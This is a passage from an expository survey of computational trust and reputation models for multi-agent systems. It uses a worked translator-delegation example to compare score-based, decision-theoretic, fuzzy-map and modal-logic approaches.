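Conte and Paolucci's definition has a loose end of its own. If reputation is a belief, two customers who have heard different things hold different beliefs, and it is unclear which of them has the translator's actual reputation in mind. The natural answer is that there is a fact about what circulates in the group, and that an individual can be wrong about it. Paolucci and Conte, in *Reputation*, accordingly treat reputation both as a property of an agent and as the process of transmitting beliefs about that property. (Other researchers have defined it instead as something that a group believes.)

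### Talk as social control

A lawsuit may cost a customer whom the translator has cheated more than the job was worth, but telling others takes little effort. They can then avoid the translator without being cheated themselves, and a translator that expects this has a reason to do honest work. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, follow Conte and Paolucci in calling this an implicit form of social control, since it needs no authority to detect offences or impose penalties. The threat of exclusion works only on agents that want future customers and cannot easily change their names. Innocent agents can also be excluded, because a rumour can lose a translator work even if it is false and not widely believed.

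Builders of scoring systems also wanted to deter cheats, but public ratings can weaken the deterrent. Sabater and colleagues describe a "courtesy equilibrium" on eBay, in which users cooperate by speaking well of one another. They cite Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu's economic analysis, in which a seller's first negative ratings lower the prices it can get and drive it out of the market. Sellers who survive this stage rarely receive negative ratings afterwards, and never enough to spoil their good name, so even a good seller may be tempted to sell defective goods. The difference between image and reputation suggests one reason for the courtesy. Someone who gives a bad rating presents it as a personal judgement, and so risks retaliation much more than someone who repeats what people say.

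### A score as one representation of reputation

Engineers often distinguish trust from reputation by the source of the evidence. *Reputation* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2016), for instance, derives trust from direct experience and reputation from witness reports. In Conte and Paolucci's terms, a witness who reports its own experience passes on an image, so what the FIRE model calls witness reputation is an average of images. Sabater and colleagues similarly equate the global reputation of online marketplaces with "centrally controlled image".

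"Reputation is a number" therefore describes how one engineering tradition represents reputation, but does not define the concept. Jøsang, who did as much as anyone to establish that tradition, uses a dictionary definition of reputation as someone's character "as seen or judged by people in general". He also points out that one can reasonably trust someone despite their bad reputation, for example because of private experience with them.

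Both sides of the disagreement accept calculation. Repage, the program that Sabater and colleagues built on Conte and Paolucci's theory, computes values for image and reputation but stores them separately, and it gives more weight to experience than to what others communicate. It also evaluates an agent's behavior as a seller separately from its reliability as an informant, a distinction that EigenTrust does not make.

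Agents can also talk about a published score, and they can pass on the reputation it conveys without believing it. A trustor that sees 0.864 beside the translator's name can tell another customer that the translator has a good rating, even if it suspects that half the reports came from the translator's friends.

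## Separating the estimate from the decision in trust models (2001–2013)

A trustor with a score of 0.864 still has to decide whether to delegate its document. For the first document, the score is above the threshold of 0.8, and delegating has an expected utility of about 5.9, compared with 4 for the trustor's own translation. For the contract, the score is below the threshold of 0.945, and delegating has an expected utility of about −5. The translator and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the estimate is too, but the trustor's willingness to depend on the translator changes. People use the word "trust" for both the estimate and the willingness. During the 2000s, researchers gave the two separate names and began to ask which of their models included a decision.

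### The old rope

Jøsang calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the willingness "decision trust." He defines reliability trust as Gambetta's subjective probability. Decision trust is how willing someone is to rely on a person or thing in particular circumstances, with "a feeling of relative security" despite the chance of a bad outcome. In his 2009 lecture slides, Jøsang credits this definition to McKnight and Chervany, who published it in 1996.

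In his example, people in a fire drill have to climb down from a third-floor window on a rope that looks old and worn. Someone who thinks the rope could break refuses to use it. If a real fire later traps the same person on the third floor, with the rope as the only way out, they will probably use it. Their opinion of the rope has not changed, but the alternative is now death by smoke or fire.

Suppose the person gives the rope a 90% chance of holding and counts death as a loss of 1,000. In the drill, completing the exercise is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, so using the rope is worthwhile only if its chance of holding is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. In the fire, suppose that staying inside means a 70% chance of death. Using the rope is then worthwhile if its chance of holding is above 30%.

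The decision about the contract can reverse in the same way. If the trustor cannot translate the contract at all, and loses 10 by missing the deadline, the required trust falls from 0.945 to 90/110, or about 0.818. The trustor now delegates at 0.864, because it expects to lose about 5 by delegating and would lose 10 otherwise.

Jøsang presents decision trust as a lesson from Falcone and Castelfranchi. He quotes their 2001 passage on the damage threshold, which had appeared almost word for word in their 2000 paper. His rope example illustrates that threshold poorly. A broken rope can kill in a drill as well as in a fire, so a person with a strict limit on damage would refuse it both times, or would find in the fire that every option exceeded the limit. Jøsang explains the change of decision between drill and fire by comparing expected utilities, weighing the chance of death on the rope against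 the chance of death in the building. He does share with Falcone and Castelfranchi the more general point that a high opinion of somebody may not be enough for a decision to depend on them.

Some philosophers would deny that the person in the fire trusts the rope. Nickel and Vaesen, in *Risk and Trust*, define trust as a disposition to rely on another *willingly*, which excludes reliance due only to coercion or a lack of alternatives. Someone who trusts must have a reason that relates to the qualities of whatever they trust. If the rope has a 0.9 probability of holding, the person has such a reason. At 0.35 they would still climb down, but it would be odd to say that they trusted the rope. It is also hard to see how they would have Jøsang's "feeling of relative security". A designer can leave this dispute open, because the agent needs the same estimate and utilities whether or not its choice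 is called trust.

Jøsang defines decision trust as an "extent" but says its most natural measure is a yes-or-no decision. *Trust Management Survey* also defines trust as the extent of a party's willingness, given the risks and incentives, and then calls the trust decision binary. One way to reconcile an extent with a binary decision is to measure willingness by how much the trustor would give up. With an estimate of 0.864, the trustor would give up as much as 1.9 more to have the first document translated, and nothing to delegate the contract. In *Analysing the Relationship Between Risk and Trust*, Jøsang and Lo Presti (2004) derived decision trust from a decision surface, a boundary between the risks an agent accepts and those it refuses. The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.945 are two points on such a boundary.

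### Does the estimate stay the same when the stakes change?

Reliability trust is supposed to be independent of the stakes, but Nickel and Vaesen discuss a puzzle that seems to challenge this. Two neighbours both remember that their bank was open on a recent Saturday. One has a trivial errand there, while the other will lose his home unless he deposits his pay before Monday. Many philosophers judge that only the first neighbour *knows* the bank will be open tomorrow, although both have the same evidence. Nickel and Vaesen suggest that high stakes may make trust harder to justify in the same way, but note that the intuition is disputed. Most of the puzzle disappears if the neighbours' beliefs are stated as probabilities. Both can put the chance at 0.95, which is high enough to rely on for the errand but too low when a home is at stake. Saying that someone "knows" the bank will be open is then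 like making a decision, because the probability required depends on the stakes.

Their other example is harder to deal with because the stakes change how the trustee is likely to behave. The organiser of a protest group under a repressive government must find members who will keep its secrets. Members there run a much greater personal risk than protesters elsewhere, so fewer people will prove reliable, and a correct estimate has to reflect this. A translator's record with leaflets may likewise overstate its reliability with a contract that it could sell to a competitor. Reliability trust therefore has to account for what the trustee stands to gain, although it can leave out the trustor's potential loss.

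### Trust because of a reputation, and despite one

Jøsang illustrates the difference between trust and reputation with two things that a trustor might normally say. It might say that it trusts someone because they are well regarded, which means that it knows the trustee's reputation and bases its trust on it. Or it might say that it trusts someone "despite" their being badly regarded, which means that it has private knowledge, perhaps from earlier dealings, that outweighs the reputation. Jøsang concludes that trust is personal and subjective, and that first-hand experience typically carries more weight than what others report.

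His own distinction allows another reading of "despite". A trustor with no private knowledge might use a disreputable translator because every alternative is worse, as with the rope in the fire. If a translator with a better reputation arrived, this trustor would switch, while one with private knowledge might well stay.

Whether a program can trust an agent "despite" its bad reputation depends on how it weighs the evidence. Suppose eight strangers have reported on the translator, two favourably and six unfavourably, for a beta score of 0.3. The trustor has had 18 good jobs from it and no bad ones, for a score of 0.95. According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013), most models take a weighted average of direct and reported evidence, and those with fixed weights mostly give each a weight of one half. Equal weights give a combined score of 0.625,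 so the trustor refuses to delegate even the first document. It would delegate only if its own experience had a weight above 0.77.

Another method in the survey increases the weight of direct experience with the number of dealings, until the trustor has had enough of them to ignore other agents:

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{N_{\min}}, \qquad N_{\min} = -\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1-\vartheta}{2}$$

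Here $\gamma$ is the weight, $N$ the number of dealings, $\varepsilon$ the error the designer will tolerate and $\vartheta$ the level of confidence. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, $N_{\min}$ is about 185. Eighteen dealings therefore have a weight of only 0.10, and the combined value is 0.36. If its own score stayed at 0.95, the trustor would need over 140 jobs before it trusted the translator with the first document. This is far too slow, because the formula doesn't account for how little evidence supports the reputation. Pooling all 26 reports in the beta formula gives 0.75. If the trustor also counts a stranger's report as half of one of its own, the score rises to 0.833, and it delegates despite the reputation.

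In his slides, Jøsang equates an agent's reputation with the average reliability trust in it. He adds on the same slide that people who communicate a reputation don't necessarily adopt it. These statements conflict when everyone repeats a damaging rumour that nobody believes, because the agent then has a bad reputation even though average trust in it is high.

### Which models include a decision?

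Designers had mostly called their systems "trust models" or "reputation models" as they pleased. In 2011, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir proposed a test based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. They argued that trust implies a decision, so a system is a trust model only if it specifies how an agent decides whom to interact with. A system that produces ratings and leaves the choice to another part of the agent does not qualify. They applied the test to 18 models in which agents make their own evaluations, excluding centralized systems such as eBay's. Eleven passed, five failed and two were borderline.

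| Model | What the agent computes | How it chooses a partner | Trust model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Situational trust | Compares it with a threshold | Yes |
| Sen and Sajja | Reputation from 0 to 1, and counts of other agents' verdicts | Follows a set selection procedure | Yes |
| Repage | Image and reputation, each spread over five grades | Unspecified | No |
| AFRAS | A range of values, wider when the evidence is weaker | Unspecified | No |
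| Regret and FIRE | A trust value and its reliability | Clear only when reliabilities are similar | Partly |

Several models change category under this test. Sandip Sen and Neelima Sajja's model was usually considered a reputation model, but it passes because it includes a procedure for choosing a partner. In it, an agent learns more from its own dealings than from watching others, because observation is noisy, and can also ask other agents for a verdict of good or bad. Michael Schillo and colleagues presented their model as a trust model, but it fails. It computes the fraction of past encounters in which another agent was honest but includes no rule for using that fraction.

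Regret and FIRE are borderline cases because their values already reflect the trustor's goals, for instance through the weights it gives to price and delivery. The highest value therefore indicates the best match, but only among agents whose values are about equally reliable. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir ask whether an agent with a trust value of 0.6 and a reliability of 1 is better than one with a value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4.

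The answer depends on what the trustor assumes when it lacks evidence. Suppose it weights the computed value by its reliability and gives the remaining weight to a default. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.5, the less familiar agent gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 and narrowly wins. On Regret's scale from −1 to 1, with a default of 0, it gets 0.32 and loses clearly. A trustor with many documents to come has a further reason to try the less familiar agent, because it could keep using that agent if the 0.8 proved accurate. Yu and colleagues describe several methods that balance this exploration against using partners already known to be good, but they found far more examples of the simple rule of picking the highest score.

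That simple rule also shows that the test is easy to pass, because a designer can turn almost any scoring system into a trust model by adding an instruction to choose the agent with the highest score. The trustor will then always choose somebody. If the best available translator scores 0.7, it gets the contract, even if the trustor would do much better to keep the work. Decision trust in Jøsang's sense requires the trustor to consider the stakes and the option of not delegating, as well as the ranking.

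Pinyol and Sabater-Mir attribute to Castelfranchi and Falcone the idea that there is no trust without delegation. This is narrower than the original theory, in which a trustor that thinks highly of a translator but doesn't hand over the document still has core trust. The decision test is more useful for finding gaps in models than for defining trust. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir also recorded whether each model explains how an agent forms its evaluations. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model passes the decision test but does not explain how the agent forms its beliefs. Repage, AFRAS, Regret and FIRE explain the evaluations in detail but fail or only partly pass the decision test. Only BDI+Repage, which connects Repage's evaluations to an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, met all their criteria.

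### Where reputation enters the decision

Staab and Muller (2010), in *MITRA*, proposed a general plan for such models, in which an agent observes behaviour, evaluates its observations, combines the evaluations into trust beliefs and then makes a decision. To decide, the agent first forms a trust intention, which covers the situations in which it is prepared to rely on the other agent, and then applies it when a particular case comes up. The trustor might intend to use the translator for anything except contracts, but still not send today's leaflet because the translator is busy.

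Many models combine forming the intention to trust with weighing that intention against a partner's availability. Staab and Muller wanted to separate these steps because only the first is specific to trust. The second is a problem of choosing by several criteria, which another field already studies. The intention also need not follow mechanically from the agent's beliefs, since an agent may overlook a partner's bad record to give it a chance to reform.

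Their classification seems to contradict Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's. It attributes trust intentions to Marsh's model and Regret but not to Sen and Sajja's model, even though Sen and Sajja's passed the decision test and Regret passed only partly. The two classifications probably measure different things. A model can go from a belief to a choice without an intermediate intention, and Regret can combine beliefs in light of the agent's goals without completing the choice.

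Staab and Muller's plan also lets an agent keep its own belief about a translator separate from its estimate of what a group believes and use both in forming its intention, whereas most models blend reputation into a single estimate. The difference matters if the trustor's client has heard gossip about the translator. Suppose the trustor's own estimate is 0.95, so delegating the first document is worth 8.5, but the client will complain on learning who translated it. If the complaint reduces that value by 3, delegating is still worth 5.5, which is better than the trustor translating the document itself. If the complaint reduces it by 6, the trustor should do the work itself, even though the translator's work would almost certainly be good. Averaging 0.95 with a reputation of 0.3 would lead the trustor to refuse in both cases, wrongly in the first and for the wrong reason in the second. Here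 the reputation belongs with the utilities, because it affects what the trustor gains from a success and is little evidence of the chance of one.

The estimate is less clearly separate from the decision when it uses reports from witnesses. In Staab and Muller's plan, the agent filters reports according to which witnesses it has decided to trust. A trustor that computes 0.864 from 20 reports has therefore already decided to trust the witnesses who sent them, and a mistake in those decisions will affect the estimate.

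### Choosing a partner and safeguards together

Yu and colleagues divide trusting into evaluation and decision-making, and find very little research on the second. They list Burnett and colleagues among the exceptions. In Burnett and colleagues' 2011 model, the trustor chooses a partner and a way to control it together. For every candidate, it works out the best contract under each available arrangement, including payment by result, monitoring and incentives that depend on reputation. It then picks the combination with the highest expected utility, or abstains if no combination is better than abstaining.

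Suppose the trustor can choose between two translators. One succeeds 82% of the time whatever the trustor does, and delegating the first document to it is worth 4.6. The other is the translator whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% with a bonus, and delegating to it is worth about 5.2 after paying the bonus. A trustor that ranks the translators by their success rates without a bonus picks the first, but it would gain about 0.6 more by comparing the value of each option, including any bonus, and picking the second.

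Burnett and colleagues tested the model with 40 trustors and 500 trustees, in temporary groups of ten that lasted five rounds each. Trustors that used only an overall estimate of each trustee gained an average of about 1.8 per interaction. Those that could also pay by result, but could not monitor, gained roughly nothing, because setting such payments requires knowing how well a trustee performs at each level of effort, and they had no way to find out. Monitoring gave trustors this evidence and raised the average gain to about 2.4. Adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6.

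The trustors monitored less as they learned more, but never stopped entirely, because new agents kept arriving. The stakes in this simulation were rather low. Success was worth 12 and failure −1, so a trustor that paid 3 for the job under the simplest arrangement needed only a 31% chance of success to break even. A larger loss would have better tested whether the method prevents the paralysis that Burnett and colleagues had in mind.

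Nickel and Vaesen would describe the safeguards differently, because they think monitoring and insurance reduce the trustor's reliance on the trustee and therefore the need for trust. This is compatible with the simulation. The trustor may need less trust in the trustee while monitoring it, and meanwhile learn whether it can stop monitoring later.

### Is this only decision theory?

A critic could fairly say that research on trust models gave new names to old quantities. Decision theory has always kept probabilities apart from utilities, and that distinction is enough to explain the rope example. Burnett and colleagues took their method for designing contracts from economics. In *Risk Models for Trust-Based Access Control (TBAC)*, Dimmock, Bacon and colleagues also based their decision model on economic theory, and illustrated it with agents that help one another detect spam.

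Jøsang considers Williamson's version of this objection. He replies that economic models are abstract and don't explain how to build reputation systems, whereas research on trust covers how to collect, securely process and distribute the relevant information. He defends the research well but concedes the objection to the concept of trust, because an engineer could build all of these systems and call their output an estimated success rate.

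Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory departs from standard decision theory in places, notably in its damage threshold, and people depart from it too. In the experiments of *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, changes in the possible outcomes affected people's trust more than comparable changes in how likely the other person was to reciprocate. As a result, they trusted too much when reciprocity was improbable and too little when it was probable. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found that people were also more willing to trust another person than to take an individual risk. These findings count against expected utility as a description of human trust, but they give no reason to build the same errors into a software agent. They also make it more useful to record the estimate separately from the decision, since someone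 with a reasonable estimate may still fail to act on it.

Trust models had not always separated the estimate from the decision, although the critic is right that this split is ordinary decision theory. Marsh's situational trust mixes the two, so a trustor that passes the number to another agent also passes on its own utilities. A trustor that only reports refusing to use the translator does the same, because a customer who needs a leaflet translated cannot tell that the refusal concerned a contract. A marketplace can usefully publish a score of 0.864 to all its customers, but each customer has to supply its own losses and alternatives.

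## Building the theory into software agents (2002–2024)

Each customer also needs its own beliefs about the translator. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula multiplies the strengths of these beliefs, such as 0.9 and 0.6, but their 1998 theory has no rule for calculating them. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir criticized this gap in their review, and thought that a 2008 logic based on the theory left the matter just as unclear. But Castelfranchi and Falcone had offered one answer in 2003, and others followed later with working programs.

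### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of nodes joined by arrows. Each node holds a value, commonly between −1 and 1, and each arrow has a weight for how strongly one node raises or lowers another. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Pezzulo (2003), in *Integrating Trustfulness and Decision Using Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, implemented the theory of trust as such a network. The sources of a belief are direct experience, the category the trustee belongs to, reasoning, and reputation. These feed beliefs about the trustee's competence, disposition and harmlessness, and about the surrounding conditions, and the beliefs feed a value for trust. In a typical map, a program computes each node $j$ from the nodes $i$ that feed it:

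$$A_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}A_i\Big)$$

Here $A$ is a node's value, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of an arrow, and $f$ is a function that keeps the result in range, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

Suppose the trustor has never used the translator. Membership of a professional body suggests a competence of 0.8, and the trustor gives this kind of evidence a weight of 0.6. Gossip suggests −0.4, with a weight of 0.3. The sum is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, which the function turns into a competence belief of about 0.35. If the trustor learns that the gossip came from a rival and sets its weight to zero, the belief rises to about 0.45. Castelfranchi and colleagues wanted this behaviour because they think the credibility of a belief depends on the credibility of its sources.

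In a companion study, they applied the maps to medical care at home and compared a doctor with a machine, in emergencies and in routine treatment. A small example shows why the situation matters. Suppose the doctor has a competence of 0.9 but an availability of only 0.3, and the machine has a competence of 0.5 and an availability of 0.9. In an emergency, availability has a weight of 0.7 and competence 0.3. In routine care, the weights are the other way round. (These figures are for illustration and do not come from the study.)

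| Situation | Trust in the doctor | Trust in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Routine care | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The patient should use the machine in an emergency and the doctor otherwise, even though the machine and the doctor are the same in both cases. A single fixed rating for each could not produce both choices. Giving availability more weight in an emergency doesn't necessarily mix the stakes into the estimate of success, because help that arrives too late is likely to fail, so availability affects the chance of success more in an emergency.

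Adding up weighted beliefs has the same drawback as using Marsh's threshold, because a lot of one quality can make up for a lack of another. Even if the evidence put the machine's competence at −0.4, the map would give it a higher score than the doctor in an emergency, 0.47 to 0.45. Under the 1998 product formula, a trustor would reject a machine with no medical ability, however quickly it arrived. The map's output is also not a probability, so a trustor cannot compare it with the 0.8 that the first document requires. Castelfranchi and colleagues used the maps for the decision to delegate as well as for the evaluation, which avoids that comparison but requires the designer to choose even more weights.

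### Trust in an action here and now

The French project ForTrust set out to define what a trustor believes before attaching any numbers. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, who included Castelfranchi, wrote the theory in modal logic, which adds operators such as "agent $i$ believes that" to ordinary logic. On their account, trustor $i$ trusts trustee $j$ to do $\alpha$ in order to achieve $\varphi$ when $i$ has the goal $\varphi$ and believes that $j$ is capable of doing $\alpha$, that doing it would achieve $\varphi$, and that $j$ intends to do it. They call this occurrent trust, because it concerns a particular action here and now:

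$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{OccTrust}(i,j,\alpha,\varphi) =\;& \mathrm{Pref}_i\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi \\
\wedge\;& \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot \\
\wedge\;& \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi \\
\wedge\;& \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line expresses the goal as a preference for futures in which $\varphi$ eventually holds. $\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every possible way for $j$ to do $\alpha$. The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction, so $\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot$ is true only if $j$ cannot do $\alpha$. The second line negates this, so it means that $j$ can do $\alpha$. In the last line, $\top$ is a statement that is always true, and $\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$ means that $j$ is about to do $\alpha$.

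The definition divides what Castelfranchi and Falcone had called competence into capability and power. A translator that can produce only an unusable translation has the capability but not the power to achieve the goal. This distinction is useful, but the definition blurs the one between internal and external factors. Herzig and colleagues treat capability and power as external and only intention as internal, whereas the 2000 theory treated both ability and will as internal. The logic of Herzig and colleagues therefore classifies both a translator that does not know the language and one whose connection is down as incapable, even though lessons would help the first and a second network line would help the other.

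### Why capability plus intention amounts to acting

Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, shortened the definition in 2009. They used three principles about an agent $j$ and an action $\alpha$:

$$(\neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot \wedge \mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top) \rightarrow \mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

$$\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top \rightarrow \mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

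$$\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\varphi \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\neg\varphi$$

By the first principle, an agent that can act and prefers to act does so. By the second, an agent acts only if it prefers to. The third rules out an action that brings about $\varphi$ when every possible performance would bring about the opposite. Putting $\top$ for $\varphi$ in the third gives $\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot$, meaning that whatever an agent does, it can do. Acting therefore implies both capability and intention, and the first principle supplies the converse:

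$$(\neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot \wedge \mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

Besides its goal, the trustor then needs to believe only that the translator will act and that the action will produce a usable translation. Together, these two beliefs give it the fulfilment belief from the 2000 list.

The proof is sound, but the principles describe a rather idealised agent. It never acts by accident, forgets, or tries to start and fails. It also does not need persistence, because the action happens at once. To represent a translator that abandons a long document halfway through, a designer would have to divide the job into steps and ask about the translator's intention at each one.

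### Trust before there is a job

A trustor with nothing to translate today has no occurrent trust in any translator, though it may well know which one it would use. Herzig and colleagues call this dispositional trust. The trustor need only think it possible that it will one day have the goal. Its beliefs become conditional and apply from now on. The belief about intention, for example, becomes

$$\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Henceforth}\,(\kappa \rightarrow \mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top)$$

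where $\kappa$ is the condition under which the translator is willing to work, perhaps that it believes the customer has ordered and paid. Capability and power have conditions of their own. In the example that Herzig and colleagues use, a seller can send a product if it is not ill and has an address for the buyer, and the product will arrive if the address is right and the postal service is not on strike.

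The condition for willingness can also specify why the trustee would act. One trustee acts whenever it believes the trustor wants it to, and another whenever it believes it is obliged to. A trustor that knows which kind it is dealing with can tell whether to make a request or point to a contract.

Dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust when a job arrives. Suppose the trustor now has the goal and believes that all three conditions hold. It can then drop "henceforth", since whatever holds from now on holds now, and infer each unconditional belief from the matching conditional one. Occurrent trust does not imply dispositional trust, because a trustor may be sure of a translator today without expecting anything of it next year. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir mistakenly write that it does. The implication holds only for the goals, since a present goal is also a possible one.

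A designer has to choose the conditions carefully. A translator might be able to work only on weekdays, when it has its dictionaries, and willing to work only at weekends. Each conditional belief would be true, so the trustor would have dispositional trust in a translator that will never translate anything. Herzig and colleagues noticed this problem and showed how to fix it by requiring the trustor to think it possible for all the conditions to hold when the goal arises. They left this requirement out of the main definition for simplicity.

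### Reputation as a group belief

Herzig and colleagues define reputation the same way as dispositional trust, but replace the trustor's beliefs with those of a group. A translator has a reputation in a group for doing good work if the group could have a use for such work and believes that, under suitable conditions, the translator is able and willing to do it. The definition requires a possible use because it would be odd to say someone has a reputation for drinking coffee after lunch when nobody cares whether they do.

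Members of a group hold a group belief in this sense when they publicly accept it, even if none of them believes it privately. Ten customers who are satisfied with the translator can therefore belong to a group that believes the translator is careless. Computer scientists more often use common belief, which rules this out because every member must hold the belief and believe that the others hold it.

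Under this definition, a reputation exists in the group, even when different customers have heard different things. Conte and Paolucci had left unclear where it exists in that case. But the logic also includes the rule that if a group believes something, every member believes that the group believes it. So if a customer has not heard the gossip, either the translator has no such reputation or the customer is outside the group. This rule suits a village better than an online marketplace, where most customers have heard nothing about most translators.

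A trustor also cannot derive anything about the translator's work from the translator's reputation, because the logic deliberately has no rule for inferring what a member believes from what the group believes. Herzig and colleagues left the use of reputation in forming trust to future work. They also compared their definition with five others on eight features. Theirs had all eight, which is unsurprising because they had taken the features from it, and eBay's had only one.

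### A program with graded beliefs

Hübner and colleagues wrote an agent in Jason, a language for programs organised around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI agents). They gave each belief a strength between 0 and 1. The agent had to buy appraisals of paintings from other agents in a contest that researchers used to compare trust models.

The agent based the strength of its beliefs on its own records. Its belief that a partner would act was as strong as the share of past requests the partner had answered, and the agent held that belief only if the share was above 0.9. Its belief in a partner's power depended on a running measure of quality that Hübner and colleagues call an image. The image started at 0.5 and was updated after each round to the average of the old image and the latest quality. To rely on a partner's power, the agent needed an image above 0.5 and also had to consider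 the partner sincere.

A translator that has answered 19 of 20 requests gets a strength of 0.95 for acting. After two rounds of work, each of quality 0.9, its image has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.8. The strength of trust is the smaller of the two values, 0.8.

The product formula would give 0.76. Taking the minimum has the advantage that splitting one belief into several does not lower trust. A trustor with four beliefs at 0.9 has a trust of 0.9, whereas the product would be 0.66. But two beliefs at 0.6 also give 0.6, and if those were probabilities, the chance that both are true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, so this method gives the highest value in that range. Hübner and colleagues' strengths follow different rules from probabilities, and can be used to rank partners, but not to tell whether the best one is good enough for a contract.

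The program also loses the distinction between capability and intention, which the theory was meant to preserve. Since the two together are equivalent to acting, the agent does not estimate them separately and only counts answers. If a translator fails to answer, the agent cannot tell whether the translator was unwilling or had lost its connection.

Newcomers get no trust, because the agent has no requests to count. When it has too few trusted partners, it gathers evidence by picking others at random from those it considers sincere. The published code departs from the formula. The code divides the reward for each opinion by the number of opinions received and then updates the image after every one, so three good opinions in a single round would push a new partner's image below the cut-off of 0.5.

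### From image and reputation to a plan

Unlike Hübner and colleagues' agent, which never asked others about a partner's reputation, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's BDI+Repage uses what others report. A BDI+Repage agent has separate compartments for beliefs, desires, intentions, Repage, planning and communication, each with its own logic. Bridge rules connect the compartments by making a formula true in one when certain formulas hold in others.

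Repage's evaluations enter the belief compartment as statements of the form $(B_i[\alpha]\varphi,\, p)$, meaning that agent $i$ believes $\varphi$ will hold with probability $p$ after action $\alpha$. Suppose the trustor's image of the translator assigns probabilities to five grades, from very bad to very good, and the probabilities of the grades that count as usable add up to 0.864. A bridge rule can then produce the belief that sending the document will lead to a usable translation with probability 0.864. The desire compartment records how much satisfaction or disgust, from 0 to 1, the agent would get from each result, and the strength of an intention reflects the balance between satisfaction and disgust.

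If the trustor divides the earlier utilities by 100 to fit this scale and computes the balance as a simple expected value, it correctly delegates the first document and keeps the contract.

Bridge rules can also handle the client who has heard gossip. A designer can write a rule that makes the agent expect a complaint when the reputation is bad, without changing its estimate of the work. The designer still has to decide what the agent should believe about the work itself when its image is good but the reputation is bad, and different rules would produce agents with different beliefs.

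### Checking trust between people and robots

Huang and colleagues developed their probabilistic logic so that a designer could check whether a statement about trust is true in a complete model of a system, including the goals and intentions of everyone in it. They were thinking of people relying on robots, and mention a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot as a case of too much trust.

In their logic, an agent's beliefs about another agent's mind start from prior probabilities, which they call preference functions. These may come from experience, social norms or personal taste, and are equal for all possibilities if the agent knows nothing. The agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it observes what the other does.

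Their example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, and can either share it equally or keep it all. Alice may have an active attitude to investment, in which case she invests with probability 0.9, or a passive one, in which case she does so with probability 0.3. Bob begins by giving a probability of 2/3 to her being active. When she invests, this becomes

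$$\frac{\tfrac23 \times 0.9}{\tfrac23 \times 0.9 + \tfrac13 \times 0.3} = \frac67.$$

Bob shares if he wants long-term profit and is confident enough that Alice is active. If he requires a confidence of 0.8, he shares only because she invested. This is one way trust can create trustworthiness, a possibility Falcone and Castelfranchi raised in 2001.

Alice does not know this. She gives Bob an even chance of wanting long-term profit and a 3/4 chance of sharing if he does, so she puts the probability of getting her 20 dollars at 3/8. Investing would return 7.50 dollars on average, so if she cares only about money, she should keep her 10 dollars.

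The logic also includes the dependence belief, which the formula of 2000 left out. In the weak form of this belief, the trustor compares its chance of success if it relies on the trustee with its best chance alone. A trustor that succeeds 60% of the time alone depends weakly on a translator that succeeds 75% of the time. But delegating the first document to this translator is worth 2.5, while doing the work alone is worth 4, because failure is much worse when the trustor has delegated. The comparison omits utilities, so it cannot replace the decision rule.

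Since no algorithm can check every statement in the full logic, a designer has to restrict the statements or the system. In a simpler version of the logic, a computer can check a statement in polynomial time if the agents never change their minds and the statement concerns their goals and intentions but not beliefs or trust.

### Trust for a reason

Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, criticise both score-based and cognitive models. A new seller has no scores, and people can fake scores. For example, The Shed at Dulwich became Tripadvisor's top-rated London restaurant in 2017 although it served fake food. Cognitive models capture more of what trust involves, but each requires its user to accept a fixed list of conditions that are hard to estimate in practice, and they often ignore scores and official checks.

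Their own logic, SBTrust, has no fixed list. An agent trusts a statement $\psi$ for a reason $\varphi$ when it believes $\varphi$ and also believes that $\varphi$ supports $\psi$:

$$T_\varphi\,\psi = B(\varphi) \wedge B(\varphi \rightsquigarrow \psi)$$

The arrow means that $\psi$ holds in the most likely situations where $\varphi$ holds. In one of their examples, a customer trusts that a seller is good for a single reason, which combines the customer's occurrent trust in the seller, the seller's top rating and the marketplace's authentication of the seller.

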